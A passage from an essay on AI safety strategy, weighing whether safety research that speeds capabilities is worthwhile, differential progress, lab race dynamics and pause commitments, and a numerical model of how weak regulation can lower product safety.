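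One response is to avoid safety work that substantially advances capabilities. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that such work should require overwhelming evidence of its benefits, because people who stand to gain money and prestige from it are inclined to find reasons for doing it. A single group can also publish an advance without anyone else's consent, so the most optimistic group may publish even when most others would hold back.

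In the comments, a former DeepMind alignment researcher replied that many safety researchers face pressure in the opposite direction, because they feel uncomfortable about contributing to a possible catastrophe and their colleagues approve more of safety work than of capability work. The commenter also objected to rejecting anything that has a harmful effect without considering its benefits. By the condition above, work that brings AI forward by three days but removes 5 percent of the danger is clearly worthwhile, because the lost time adds only about 0.6 percent to it.

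Others would ignore small speed-ups because few people work on safety, and the time they spend worrying about these effects could go into research. If 100 safety researchers together bring AI forward by a week, each is responsible for less than two hours on average, and needs to remove only about one part in 7,000 of the danger to make up for it.

But an average is misleading when one widely adopted method, such as RLHF, may cause most of the acceleration. A researcher can reasonably ignore side effects on capabilities when testing one model for a particular fault, but not when publishing a general way to improve reinforcement learning.

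A more ambitious proposal is differential progress, which here means speeding up abilities that are useful for safety, such as finding security flaws or checking other AI systems, relative to other abilities. Christiano also argued that releasing existing abilities gradually can prevent a sudden jump later. He thought that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly.

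It is hard to advance only the useful abilities, because an agent that can run safety experiments can usually run capability experiments too. If such agents double the pace of capability research but make safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the 18-month period shrinks to nine months. In that time, safety researchers do work that would have taken 13.5 months at the old pace. In Gan's calibration, losing the other 4.5 months' worth of work would make any given model at the end of the period about 47 percent more dangerous. If both kinds of research doubled in speed, safety researchers would still do the full 18 months' worth of work.

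Christiano's argument about sudden jumps has a similar difficulty, because people can't always tell whether work reveals an ability that models already have or creates a new one. Another commenter suggested that revealing an existing ability early is clearly good only if others would almost certainly find it anyway and the discovery doesn't attract more money or lead to further advances. ChatGPT probably met the first condition, but it didn't meet the second.

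People who favour binding rules point out that voluntary safety work slows only the companies willing to do it. In August 2026, days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic had once promised to stop training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but dropped that promise in February. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

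Economic models differ on how much one company's restraint can achieve. According to UChicago Harris's (2026) summary of work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a convincing commitment to safety should lead rivals to slow down too. In Gan's race model, rivals slow down only partway, so a rule that applies to every company works much better than one company acting alone.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But it sets no penalties or limit on the speed of development, and Gan expects that it won't slow the race. Gan finds that labs would slow down if they all published their capability discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals.

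A badly placed rule can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models an AI developer and a firm that adapts the developer's system for customers. The numbers below are invented, but they fit the simplest version of the model.

Suppose each unit of safety in a refund agent brings in $4 million, which the AI company and the retailer share equally. Each firm can add *x* units at a cost of *x*² million dollars. Without a rule, each adds one unit, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The agent then has two units of safety, and each firm earns $3 million.

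Suppose a regulator now requires the retailer's finished agent to have at least 1.6 units of safety. The AI company stops adding safety because the retailer has to supply whatever is missing. The AI company's profit rises to $3.2 million, the retailer's falls to $0.64 million, and the agent has 1.6 units of safety instead of 2.

If the regulator instead requires 1.5 units from the AI company and three in the finished agent, safety rises to three units and each firm earns $3.75 million. Each firm benefits from the other's extra work, which neither would have done without the rule. Rules can therefore raise both safety and profits, but a regulator must know enough about costs to set the right requirements for each firm.

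Rules also need safety research to work. OpenAI could apply its release rules to Astra only because it could test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. But *Against racing to AGI* points out that such tests lose much of their value if competition prevents a company from stopping when it finds a danger.
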